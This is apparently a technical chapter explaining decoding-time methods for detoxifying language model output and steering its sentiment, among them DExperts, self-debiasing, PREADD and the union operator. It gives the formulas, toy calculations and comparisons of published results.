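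## Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert: DExperts

GeDi computes a next-token distribution for each of two classes and converts these distributions into class probabilities before applying them to the base model. DExperts, short for decoding-time experts, skips the conversion. It adds the logits of an expert, a model of text with the wanted attribute, to the base model's logits and subtracts the logits of an anti-expert, a model of text with the unwanted attribute.

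### The formula

Let z be the base model's logits for the next token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues define the steered distribution as

P̃(v | s) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The number α is the steering strength. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

P̃(v | s) ∝ P(v | s) × (P⁺(v | s) / P⁻(v | s))^α

A token gains weight if it is more probable under the expert than under the anti-expert, and loses weight if it is less probable. If both models assign it the same probability, its weight stays the same, however high or low that probability is. Setting α to 0 returns the base model.

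Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "her" is harmless in itself, but here it probably leads to violence. Suppose only three words can follow, with these invented probabilities, and α is 2:

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Ratio squared | Base × ratio squared | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
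| her | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.200 | 0.68 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.450 | 0.25 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.775. The expert gives "her" a probability of 0.30, but the anti-expert gives it twice that, so its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.07. In an example from Liu and colleagues' slides, GPT-2 continues the prompt with "her hand" and DExperts continues it with "the car keys off the hook".

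### One decoding step

To generate each token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the text so far, which takes three forward passes.
2. It finds the base model's nucleus, for instance with p at 0.9, and sets the base logit of every other token to minus infinity.
3. It adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the logits that remain.
4. It applies the softmax and draws a token from the result, with no further truncation.
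5. It appends the token to the text, which all three models then take as input for the next step.

DExperts truncates to the base model's nucleus before combining the scores, because division can inflate a token from the tail. Ordinary nucleus sampling would truncate afterwards. With α at 2, a fourth word with a base probability of one in 1,000 and a ratio of 100 would get a weight of 10, against 1.775 for the other three words together, and the program would pick it about 85 per cent of the time. Truncating first prevents this by removing the word before the experts can affect its score.

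Because of the same rule, DExperts can only reorder tokens that are already likely under the base model. If all of those tokens are bad, it will still choose one of them. The three models must also share a vocabulary, because the formula combines their scores token by token.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

For toxicity, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on public comments from a Jigsaw competition on Kaggle. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments for the anti-expert and 1.4 million non-toxic ones for the expert. They trained each model for one pass over its data, which on a single graphics card took 18 minutes for the smallest anti-expert and about 14 and a half hours for the largest expert.

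The expert's text had to come from the same source as the anti-expert's, even though clean text is easy to find elsewhere. Both models learn how people write in comment sections, and dividing the expert's probabilities by the anti-expert's cancels most of that shared style, as it does between GeDi's two codes.

The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and α was 2. Each method generated 25 continuations for each of the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table gives the perplexity of the output under GPT-2 XL. "Small", "medium" and "large" refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert.

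| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert used alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
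| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With large experts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128. If every prompt had the same risk, the share of single continuations that were toxic would have fallen from 2.9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Perplexity rose by about a quarter, roughly as much as with DAPT, which reduced toxicity much less. Diversity hardly changed.

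The non-toxic expert, used alone, still produced at least one toxic continuation for 46 per cent of harmless prompts, even though it was trained on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. But it becomes very effective when the formula subtracts a toxic model's logits from its own. Fine-tuning on clean text shifts a model's probabilities only a little. The subtraction isolates that shift, and α enlarges it.

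Small experts removed slightly more toxicity than large ones but raised perplexity further, possibly because they steered a little harder at the same α. The toxicity gap of one percentage point is barely larger than chance would produce on 10,000 prompts, and it comes from only one trained pair of each size.

Liu and colleagues also had people compare continuations from DExperts with those from other methods. For each comparison, they drew two continuations from each method for 120 of the prompts, and three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. The workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent.

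This margin looks small beside a fourfold drop in toxicity probability because the two tests measure different things. Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the workers compared one randomly drawn continuation from each model. Perhaps 3 or 4 per cent of GPT-2's continuations of such prompts score as toxic, so most pairs contained no toxic text and gave the workers little reason to prefer either one. The 10-point margin is larger than this rate would predict, so the workers presumably also noticed differences between texts that both scored below 0.5. A reader of a single continuation will seldom notice the benefit, which matters most to a service that generates millions of them.

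### GPT-3, small datasets and running time

DExperts needs only next-token probabilities from the base model. In 2021, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 gave users the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for DExperts to reweight those tokens and sample from them.

Liu and colleagues also steered Ada, a small model in the GPT-3 series, with the expert and anti-expert built from GPT-2 Large. GPT-3 uses the same tokens as GPT-2, so the models' scores could be combined. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111 and the average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293, similar to the drops on GPT-2. The expert and anti-expert therefore don't have to be built from the model they steer. The published results for Ada cover only toxicity, so they don't show whether its fluency held up equally well.

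The method also works with very little data. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of experts on five datasets ranging from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens and tested them on 1,000 prompts. The smallest dataset contained about 650 comments, less than 0.4 per cent of the original toxic set, and fine-tuning on it took around three minutes. The resulting experts reduced average maximum toxicity to about the level of GeDi, which had scored 0.363 on the full set of prompts. Training on more data reduced toxicity further.

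A moderator could label 650 comments in a day or two, so a forum could build an anti-expert for its own definition of harmful language instead of relying on a general one. The test doesn't show that this would work for every definition, because its comments expressed the same overt kind of toxicity that Perspective API measures.

Three models cost more to run than one. For a continuation of up to 20 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured these times on one graphics card:

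| Method | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.094 |
| DExperts, small | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.240 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 |
| GeDi | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large | 0.334 |
| PPLM | 25.39 |

DExperts took between two and three and a half times as long as the base model to generate text. With medium-sized experts, the same size as GeDi's guide, it was slightly faster than GeDi. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small. Toxic continuations fell from 4.2 per cent to none, but generation took ten times as long.

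### Steering sentiment

Sentiment is a harder test than toxicity because a prompt can push the model strongly toward the wrong sentiment. Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and labelled the continuations as positive or negative with an automatic classifier. From these openings they selected 5,000 neutral prompts (12 or 13 positive continuations each), 2,500 negative prompts (none), and 2,500 positive prompts (24 or 25).

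Liu and colleagues trained the experts on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which people had rated on a five-point scale. They used 4,963 reviews for the positive model and 4,650 for the negative one. Training took about three minutes per model at the largest size and about half a minute at the smallest. The same pair can steer text toward either sentiment, because a negative α swaps the roles of expert and anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. They acknowledge that any such control could be misused, because someone could deliberately produce hateful text by reversing the sign on the toxicity models.

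The table shows the results of steering toward positive text. Perplexity covers the prompts in both columns.

| Method | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.11 |
| DAPT on positive web text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
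| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.79 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| DExperts, small | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.08 |
| DExperts, large | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |
| Positive expert used alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |

DExperts almost always produced positive text on neutral prompts. On negative prompts, 36 per cent of its continuations were positive, more than for any other method except the expert used alone.

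The expert reaches 44 per cent, but it has learned to write film reviews and turns other subjects into them, a flaw that its perplexity of 64.32 only partly reflects. Given the opening "Trust in automation can only evolve from", it continued with "the emotions and ideas in the heart of the story", while DExperts continued with "experience and research" and went on to discuss businesses. Liu and colleagues use the example to show that DExperts can control sentiment outside its experts' training domain. The film-review vocabulary that the expert and anti-expert share largely cancels, so the subject of the text comes from the base model.

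DExperts was better at steering text toward negative sentiment than toward positive. On the positive prompts, it cut the share of positive continuations from GPT-2's 99 per cent to 36 per cent, reversing the sentiment of nearly two thirds of the texts. On the negative prompts, it reversed just over one third. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive opening is easier to turn negative than the reverse.

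The experiment might favour DExperts because the classifier that labelled the output was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the experts' reviews. The experts may therefore have learned the particular words that the classifier treats as positive. GeDi's sentiment guide was trained on a different collection, reviews from the film site IMDb. But human judgements also favoured DExperts. On negative prompts, workers rated its output as more positive, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt than that of every method they compared it with. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they preferred its sentiment to that of GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62 to 78 per cent of comparisons. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment in that direction but did much worse on fluency and relevance.

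Liu and colleagues also tried using the experts to rewrite sentences rather than continue them. They replaced the base model with BART, which takes a whole sentence as input and can reproduce it, and steered its output with the sentiment experts. With α at −3.5, "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". With α at 2, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which is positive but drops most of the content. They present these as preliminary examples and report no measurements.

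### Choosing the steering strength

The right value of α depends on the use. A marketing slogan may need to be very cheerful, while a chatbot needs only to be friendly. To measure how control affects fluency, Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted the sentiment of the output against its perplexity. Control and perplexity rose together smoothly in this range, but each further increase in α added less control for the same loss of fluency. They chose 3.2 because the curve had begun to flatten there. For toxicity, they tried values from 1.0 to 2.2 and found a similar curve.

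The three-token example shows one reason for the flattening:

| α | her | his | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of "her" by 0.28, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by only about 0.015, because so little remains. But "his" keeps gaining on "the", going from 1.5 times as likely to nearly five times as likely, although both words are acceptable. The gap between the expert's and anti-expert's logits happens to be slightly larger for "his", and α magnifies that difference along with the one that makes "her" less likely. At high α, most of the effect is to shift probability between acceptable words, which moves the text away from what the base model would have written without making it safer.

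Truncation probably helps keep the curve smooth. As α grows, the steered distribution concentrates on the token with the highest ratio, but that token must come from the base model's nucleus, so it will usually fit the sentence. GeDi's collapse at high exponents involved tokens with very low probability under the base model.

### Why subtraction alone fails

Examples of unwanted text are often easier to define than examples of wanted text. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version with no separate expert, in which the base model also plays that part. Replacing z⁺ with z in the formula gives

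P̃(v | s) = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

With α at 2, this is proportional to the cube of the base model's probability divided by the square of the anti-expert's. In the three-token example, "her" gets 0.5³ / 0.6² = 0.347, "his" gets 0.675 and "the" gets 0.2. After rescaling, these are 0.28, 0.55 and 0.16. "Her" is still four times as likely as it is with both the expert and the anti-expert. The base model gives "her" the highest probability, and cubing the probabilities increases its lead, which undoes part of the subtraction.

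This version did fairly well on toxicity, with a toxicity probability of 0.191 against GeDi's 0.217. But its perplexity was 52.02, and its Dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73, the largest loss of diversity of any method in the test. Cubing probably caused much of that loss, since it has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to a poorer contrast. The base model learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments, so the ratio between them reflects differences in the kind of writing as well as in toxicity. As a result, harmless phrases that are common in comments become less likely, along with insults.

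Subtracting the anti-expert alone barely worked for sentiment. It made 4.4 per cent of continuations of negative prompts positive, compared with 36.4 per cent when the expert was added too. The 4.4 per cent may overstate the effect. These prompts were selected because all 25 continuations from unsteered GPT-2 had been negative, but a prompt that leads to positive text 3 per cent of the time would pass that test nearly half the time. A new batch from unsteered GPT-2 would therefore have included a few positive texts too. The runs with only the anti-expert used a strength of 2 instead of 3.2, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

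The formula explains the failure. If the base model's logits equal the anti-expert's, then (1 + α)z − αz⁻ equals z, and subtraction changes nothing at any strength. On a prompt that GPT-2 always continues negatively, the base model already behaves much like the negative anti-expert, so subtraction has little effect on the prompts that most need steering. A separate positive expert still differs from the anti-expert on such prompts, so the ratio of their probabilities still shifts the output.

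Detoxification and sentiment control also differ in what counts as success. A text only has to lack toxicity to be non-toxic, so a bland sentence about a bus timetable qualifies. Avoiding negative words may produce the same sentence, which isn't positive. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that steering away from one sentiment gives too little guidance toward the other.

### Comparing direct combination with class probabilities

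Liu and colleagues concluded that combining the models' probabilities directly steers text more effectively than using them to estimate class probabilities, as GeDi does. DExperts clearly outperformed GeDi in their experiments, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

DExperts and GeDi differ in how they use r, the ratio of a token's probability under the wanted class to its probability under the unwanted one. DExperts multiplies the token's weight by r^α. GeDi uses a class probability, which at the start of a text, with both classes equally likely, is r / (1 + r) and so can never exceed 1. As a result, GeDi can suppress bad tokens but barely distinguishes good ones from excellent ones. Before either method applies its exponent, DExperts favours a token with an r of 20 over one with an r of 2 by a factor of 10, while GeDi's class probabilities are 0.95 and 0.67, a factor of only 1.4.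 The methods are much closer for unwanted tokens. Between an r of 0.5 and an r of 0.05, the factor is 10 for DExperts and 7 for GeDi. GeDi's length normalisation also weakens the steering as the text grows, whereas α stays the same at every step.

Several features of the experiment could have produced the gap without any help from this difference:

- **Training data.** Krause and colleagues trained GeDi's toxicity guide on an earlier Jigsaw collection of comments, and Liu and colleagues used that guide as it was.
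- **Truncation.** DExperts sampled only from the base model's nucleus. GeDi, like the other baselines, used ordinary nucleus sampling, which truncates after steering and can admit tokens that the base model considers unlikely. This alone might explain much of GeDi's high perplexity.
- **Repetition penalty.** Krause and colleagues designed GeDi for greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but sampled at random, which needs it less. The penalty pushes the text toward rarer words, so it probably raised GeDi's perplexity and its Dist-1, which at 0.62 was the highest in the toxicity test.
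- **Tuning.** Liu and colleagues chose α after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They ran GeDi with recommended settings, including a filter threshold τ of 0.8, although Krause and colleagues had used 0.97 against toxicity. The lower threshold exempts more tokens from the filter.

Other evidence makes some of these explanations less likely. The size of the guides can't explain the gap, because DExperts did better with two small GPT-2s than GeDi did with a medium one. Training data can't explain the sentiment results either, because GeDi's control got worse by 1 or 2 per cent when Liu and colleagues retrained its sentiment guide on the reviews they had used for their own experts. They didn't run this check for toxicity. The ranking also doesn't depend on one version of the toxicity scorer. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*,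 Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the published outputs with a newer version of Perspective API and found that most baselines, including DExperts and GeDi, kept their relative places.

A change in the sampling settings did reverse the order on toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran both methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially provocative prompts, a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt:

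| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |

DExperts had little effect on toxicity. GeDi removed far more, but its text was again less fluent. On two milder sets of prompts, the methods performed nearly the same.

Truncation may be the reason here too. At a temperature of 0.1, the base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in the three-token example become 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. If the program applies the temperature before it finds the nucleus, the nucleus contains only "her", and DExperts must choose it regardless of the experts' scores. If the program applies the temperature after combining the scores, DExperts chooses "his" almost every time. Saglam and Kalogerias observed a similar problem with SASA, another method that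 adjusts token probabilities. At low temperature, the distribution was so peaked that the adjustments barely changed it.

The advantage of DExperts is therefore well supported for sampling at a temperature of 1, the setting Liu and colleagues tuned it for. It is still unclear whether the advantage comes from skipping the class probabilities. Testing that would require running both formulas on the same pair of guides, with the same truncation, and comparing their toxicity at equal perplexity.

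## Using the model's own prompted output as the anti-expert

DExperts needs labelled text and fine-tuned models for every attribute. The base model can provide an anti-expert without any training. It continues text in the style of whatever comes before, so a sentence announcing that something hateful follows makes hateful words more likely. The model is run twice, once on the plain prompt and once with that sentence in front, and the next-token distribution from the second run can serve as the anti-expert. The two distributions share a vocabulary because they come from the same model.

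### Testing whether a model can recognise toxicity

The idea depends on the model having learned what words like "hateful" refer to. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this first. They put a text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

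P(threat) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The tests covered six attributes that Perspective API scores, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each attribute, they used the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring texts from a large collection of GPT-2's output. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL agreed with the API's labels 72.7 per cent of the time on average, and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 agreed 87.3 per cent of the time. Borderline texts, which the tests left out, would have been harder to classify.

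### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues then used the same knowledge during generation. Their method, self-debiasing, puts a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the prompt and measures how the prefix changes the probability of each token v:

Δ(v) = P(v | prompt) − P(v | prefix and prompt)

If Δ(v) is zero or positive, the prefix hasn't made the token more likely, and its weight stays at P(v | prompt). If Δ(v) is negative, the method multiplies that weight by exp(λΔ(v)), where the decay constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In terms of logits, the method adds λΔ(v) to the tokens that the prefix makes more likely and leaves the others unchanged.

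Suppose the prompt is again "The new neighbour is", with base probabilities of 0.50 for "friendly", 0.30 for "quiet" and 0.20 for "trash", and a toxic prefix changes them to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. Only "trash" becomes more likely, with a Δ of −0.35. With λ at 10, its weight is multiplied by exp(−3.5), or about 0.03. The steered probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, with "friendly" and "quiet" in the same proportion to each other as before.

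Δ is a difference between probabilities, whereas DExperts uses a ratio, so the penalty is small for words that stay rare. If the prefix raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the word becomes ten times as likely, but its Δ is only −0.009, so with λ at 10 it loses about 9 per cent of its weight. The penalty falls mainly on words that the prefix makes likely in absolute terms. But the method never raises a token's weight, so it can't boost nonsensical low-probability tokens as division can.

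To suppress several attributes at once, the method runs the model with a separate prefix for each and penalises a token according to the largest increase in its probability under any prefix. Six attributes therefore take seven passes through the model per token, including one without a prefix.

Schick and colleagues tested all six together on 1,225 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that had led a wide range of models to produce toxic text. GPT-2 XL generated 20 tokens for each prompt, using beam search. The percentages below are rates per continuation, whereas the DExperts tests reported toxicity probabilities over 25 samples.

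| Method on GPT-2 XL | Toxic continuations | Average over six attributes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not reported |
| DAPT on clean text | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

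With λ at 100, self-debiasing halved the toxicity rate without any training data. DAPT may look worse here than it should, because Schick and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean documents, against about 150,000 in the earlier study by Gehman and colleagues. Crowdworkers who read continuations of 100 of the prompts found a similar drop in toxic text, from 39.0 to 19.7 per cent. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent, even though steering had raised perplexity.

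### Why asking for clean text backfires

Schick and colleagues gave three reasons for using a prefix that calls for toxic text and then steering away from it, rather than using one that calls for clean text. Language models of the time handled negation badly. Penalising unwanted text also makes it easy to suppress several attributes at once. Most importantly, a sentence like "The following text is not racist" usually introduces something that a reader might take for racism, so using it as a prefix makes an ordinary remark about the weather less likely.

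In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) tested whether a prompt alone could make OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, less toxic. A prefix declaring that the text contained no stereotypes, threats or profanity instead raised average toxicity from 0.152 to 0.200 on 1,000 random prompts, and from 0.375 to 0.441 on the 1,000 most toxic prompts.

### PREADD: subtracting the prompted logits

Pei and colleagues' own method, PREADD (Prefix-Adaptive Decoding), uses a prefix saying that the text "perpetuates negative stereotypes, is threatening or sexually explicit, or contains profane language". Let z be the logits for the plain prompt and z⁻ those with the prefix. PREADD samples from

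softmax(z + α(z − z⁻))

This is the formula for DExperts without an expert, except that z⁻ now comes from the base model itself. Pei and colleagues set α to 1 in this notation (they write it with the opposite sign), which makes a token's weight its squared base probability divided by its probability under the toxic prefix.

The experiment used continuations of 32 tokens. Perplexity is that of the output under GPT-3.

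| Method on OPT-6.7B | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| Prefix calling for clean text | 0.200 | 0.441 | 66.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 26.6 |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| PREADD, prefix matched to the prompt | 0.122 | 0.326 | 75.5 |

FUDGE's perplexity isn't comparable with the others' because FUDGE sampled from the top 100 tokens, while the other methods sampled from the whole vocabulary. The method in the last row replaces the written description with the toxic sentence most similar to the prompt from a bank of 1,000. On toxic prompts, PREADD reduced toxicity by a fifth, four times as much as FUDGE. On random prompts, the differences between PREADD and FUDGE could be due to chance. Human raters judged 56.0 per cent of the base model's continuations of toxic prompts to be toxic, compared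 with 43.8 per cent of PREADD's.

Subtraction alone had doubled perplexity in DExperts at an α of 2. At the same α, PREADD raised it by about a third, from 62.9 to 83.3. The models and prompts differ, but the likely reason for the smaller increase is that PREADD compares a model with itself, which avoids the mismatch between web pages and comments. Perplexity still grows with α. At an α of 5, toxicity fell to 0.213, but perplexity reached 198.4.

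Reversing the sign steers the model toward the prefix instead. Adding the shift z⁻ − z once gives ordinary prompting, and adding it twice exaggerates the prompt's effect. Pei and colleagues tested this by trying to turn the openings of positive film reviews negative. The base model did so in 16.8 per cent of cases, ordinary prompting in 30.7 per cent, and the doubled shift in 63.1 per cent. But in a separate sweep over strengths, they report 41.2 per cent for adding the shift once, which should be the same as ordinary prompting. A gap of ten points on 1,000 reviews is too large to be chance, so smaller differences in these results need caution.

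### How subtraction disturbs harmless tokens

PREADD changes the weight of every token whose probability depends on the prefix, including tokens that have nothing to do with toxicity. The neighbour example shows the effect:

| Next token | Plain prompt | Toxic prefix | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | PREADD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| quiet | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
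| trash | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

PREADD makes "quiet" less likely than it was, even though the word is harmless and the toxic prefix also made it less likely. This happens because the prefix reduced "friendly" by more. PREADD favors words that are unlike toxic text, but the words most unlike toxic text are not necessarily good continuations.

At high strengths, the division can also make nonsensical tokens from the tail of the distribution too probable. Pei and colleagues found that text tended to degenerate at strengths above 2.5, mostly when they steered toward a prefix. They suggested truncating the distribution first, as DExperts does.

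The remedy in Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, is a union operator, which takes the larger of a token's two probabilities. They subtract the log of that maximum, multiplied by a number s below 1, from the plain log-probability. Their framework, which derives such formulas by minimising a sum of KL divergences, then divides the result by the sum of the weights, 1 − s. The outcome depends on which prompt favours the token:

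- If the token is no likelier under the toxic prompt, the maximum is its plain probability P, and its weight is (1 − s) log P / (1 − s), which is simply log P. Nothing changes.
- If the toxic prompt makes it likelier, with probability P⁻, its weight becomes P × (P / P⁻)^k, where k = s / (1 − s).

In the example, "friendly" and "quiet" therefore keep their proportions, at 0.625 and 0.375, and "trash" all but disappears.

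The exponent k is much larger than s. An s of 0.96 gives a k of 24, and an s of 0.99 gives a k of 99. Suppose the toxic prompt makes the word "the" 10 per cent more likely for some incidental reason. With k at 24, "the" loses 90 per cent of its weight. With k at 99, a word loses half its weight if the toxic prompt makes it just 0.7 per cent more likely. The operator protects a harmless word only if the toxic prompt doesn't make it more likely, and comes close to banning the rest. Schick and colleagues had considered banning every word that the toxic prompt makes more likely, but chose a gradual penalty because a single banned word in a test text would make the text's perplexity infinite. They also noted that even the gradual penalty often removed harmless words.

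### The comparison on forum messages

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Llama-2-13b, a base model from Meta, wrote a reply of up to about 32 tokens to each message. The table shows the replies' average toxicity score from Perspective API and their perplexity under Llama-2-13b.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
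| None | 0.288 | 13.46 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 | 15.52 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.71 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 12.73 |
| Union, s = 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.08 |
| Union, s = 0.99 | 0.186 | 12.05 |
| Union, s = 0.99, plus a toxicity classifier | 0.162 | 12.85 |

Both subtraction methods beat a trained classifier here, and combining the union operator with a classifier worked best. The ranking of the prompt-based methods is less certain because they were run at very different strengths. Dekoninck and colleagues ran self-debiasing only at λ = 10, the mildest setting Schick and colleagues tried. PREADD's weight of 0.6 corresponds to an α of 1.5 after the same division by the sum of the weights, while the union operator at s = 0.99 penalises with an exponent of 99.

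The union operator's advantage over PREADD was also small on MPT-7b, where it scored 0.188 at its higher setting, against 0.190 for PREADD. On Pythia-12b, the third base model, the gap was wider (0.171 against 0.183), and PREADD's perplexity was clearly worse. When GPT-4 compared replies to the Llama-2-13b messages, it chose the union operator (s = 0.96) in 40 per cent of cases and PREADD in 38 per cent.

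Several methods have lower perplexity than the unsteered model, but this doesn't necessarily mean better text. The model that produced the unsteered replies also computes the perplexity, so any method that favors its more probable tokens lowers the score. At this strength, PREADD does so by raising the base probabilities to the power 2.5.

These methods also run the full model again for the second prompt, whereas DExperts can use small experts. On the chat version of Llama-2-13b, adding one prompted copy raised the time per token from 24.9 to 48.4 milliseconds. Dekoninck and colleagues cut this to 30.4 milliseconds with speculative sampling, in which a calculation that takes less compute drafts several tokens and the full formula then checks them together.

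### Fixed token scores with no second run

Some attributes can be controlled without a second model or a second prompt. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, which scores every token in advance using word counts from labelled text. The score is the log of the ratio between a token's odds in texts with the wanted label and its odds in all the others, divided by the standard error of that log ratio so that a few chance occurrences don't produce a high score. At each step, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by about 4.5.

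This method is close to the fixed logit shift that Gehman and colleagues tried on GPT-2, but it applies only to plausible tokens. An and colleagues used it with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. GPT-4o, as judge, recognised the intended level in 84.5 per cent of the texts, compared with 37.1 per cent when the model had only an instruction. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points. Using the advanced scores when the target was elementary lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. Much of what readers perceive as reading level evidently depends on the choice of common words, which a lookup table is enough to control.

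DExperts scored only 35.1 per cent on the same test, but its scores match what a system would get if all its texts received the same label. This suggests a poor fit between the baseline and a three-level task more than a weakness in logit arithmetic.

A fixed table of token scores works less well for toxicity. An and colleagues tested whether the output matched a requested label, toxic or non-toxic, which doesn't directly measure detoxification. SWAI was slightly more accurate than DExperts (78.3 per cent against 76.9), but DExperts had the higher F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses (0.585 against 0.552). The 50 tokens scored most toxic include "you", "her", "black" and "women", and those scored most non-toxic include "government", "million" and "percent". Steering toward the non-toxic label therefore also steers the text toward news reports. A fixed score also ignores the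 context, which a second run of the model takes into account.

### Dependence on the model and the prompt

A prompted anti-expert works only if the prompt changes what the model writes. Dekoninck and colleagues repeated their forum test on GPT-2. On the smallest version, PREADD and the union operator lowered average toxicity only from 0.30 to 0.28, while FUDGE's trained classifier reached 0.27. On GPT-2 Large, the union operator lowered toxicity from 0.29 to 0.21. This fits the self-diagnosis test, in which the smallest GPT-2 performed at chance.

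Self-debiasing at λ = 10 failed on all four sizes of GPT-2 in that test, though it had cut toxicity by a quarter on GPT-2 XL in the original experiment. The decoding rule may explain the difference. Beam search follows the most probable tokens, whose probabilities can change a lot. Sampling often picks rarer tokens, whose Δ is too small for a mild λ to matter.

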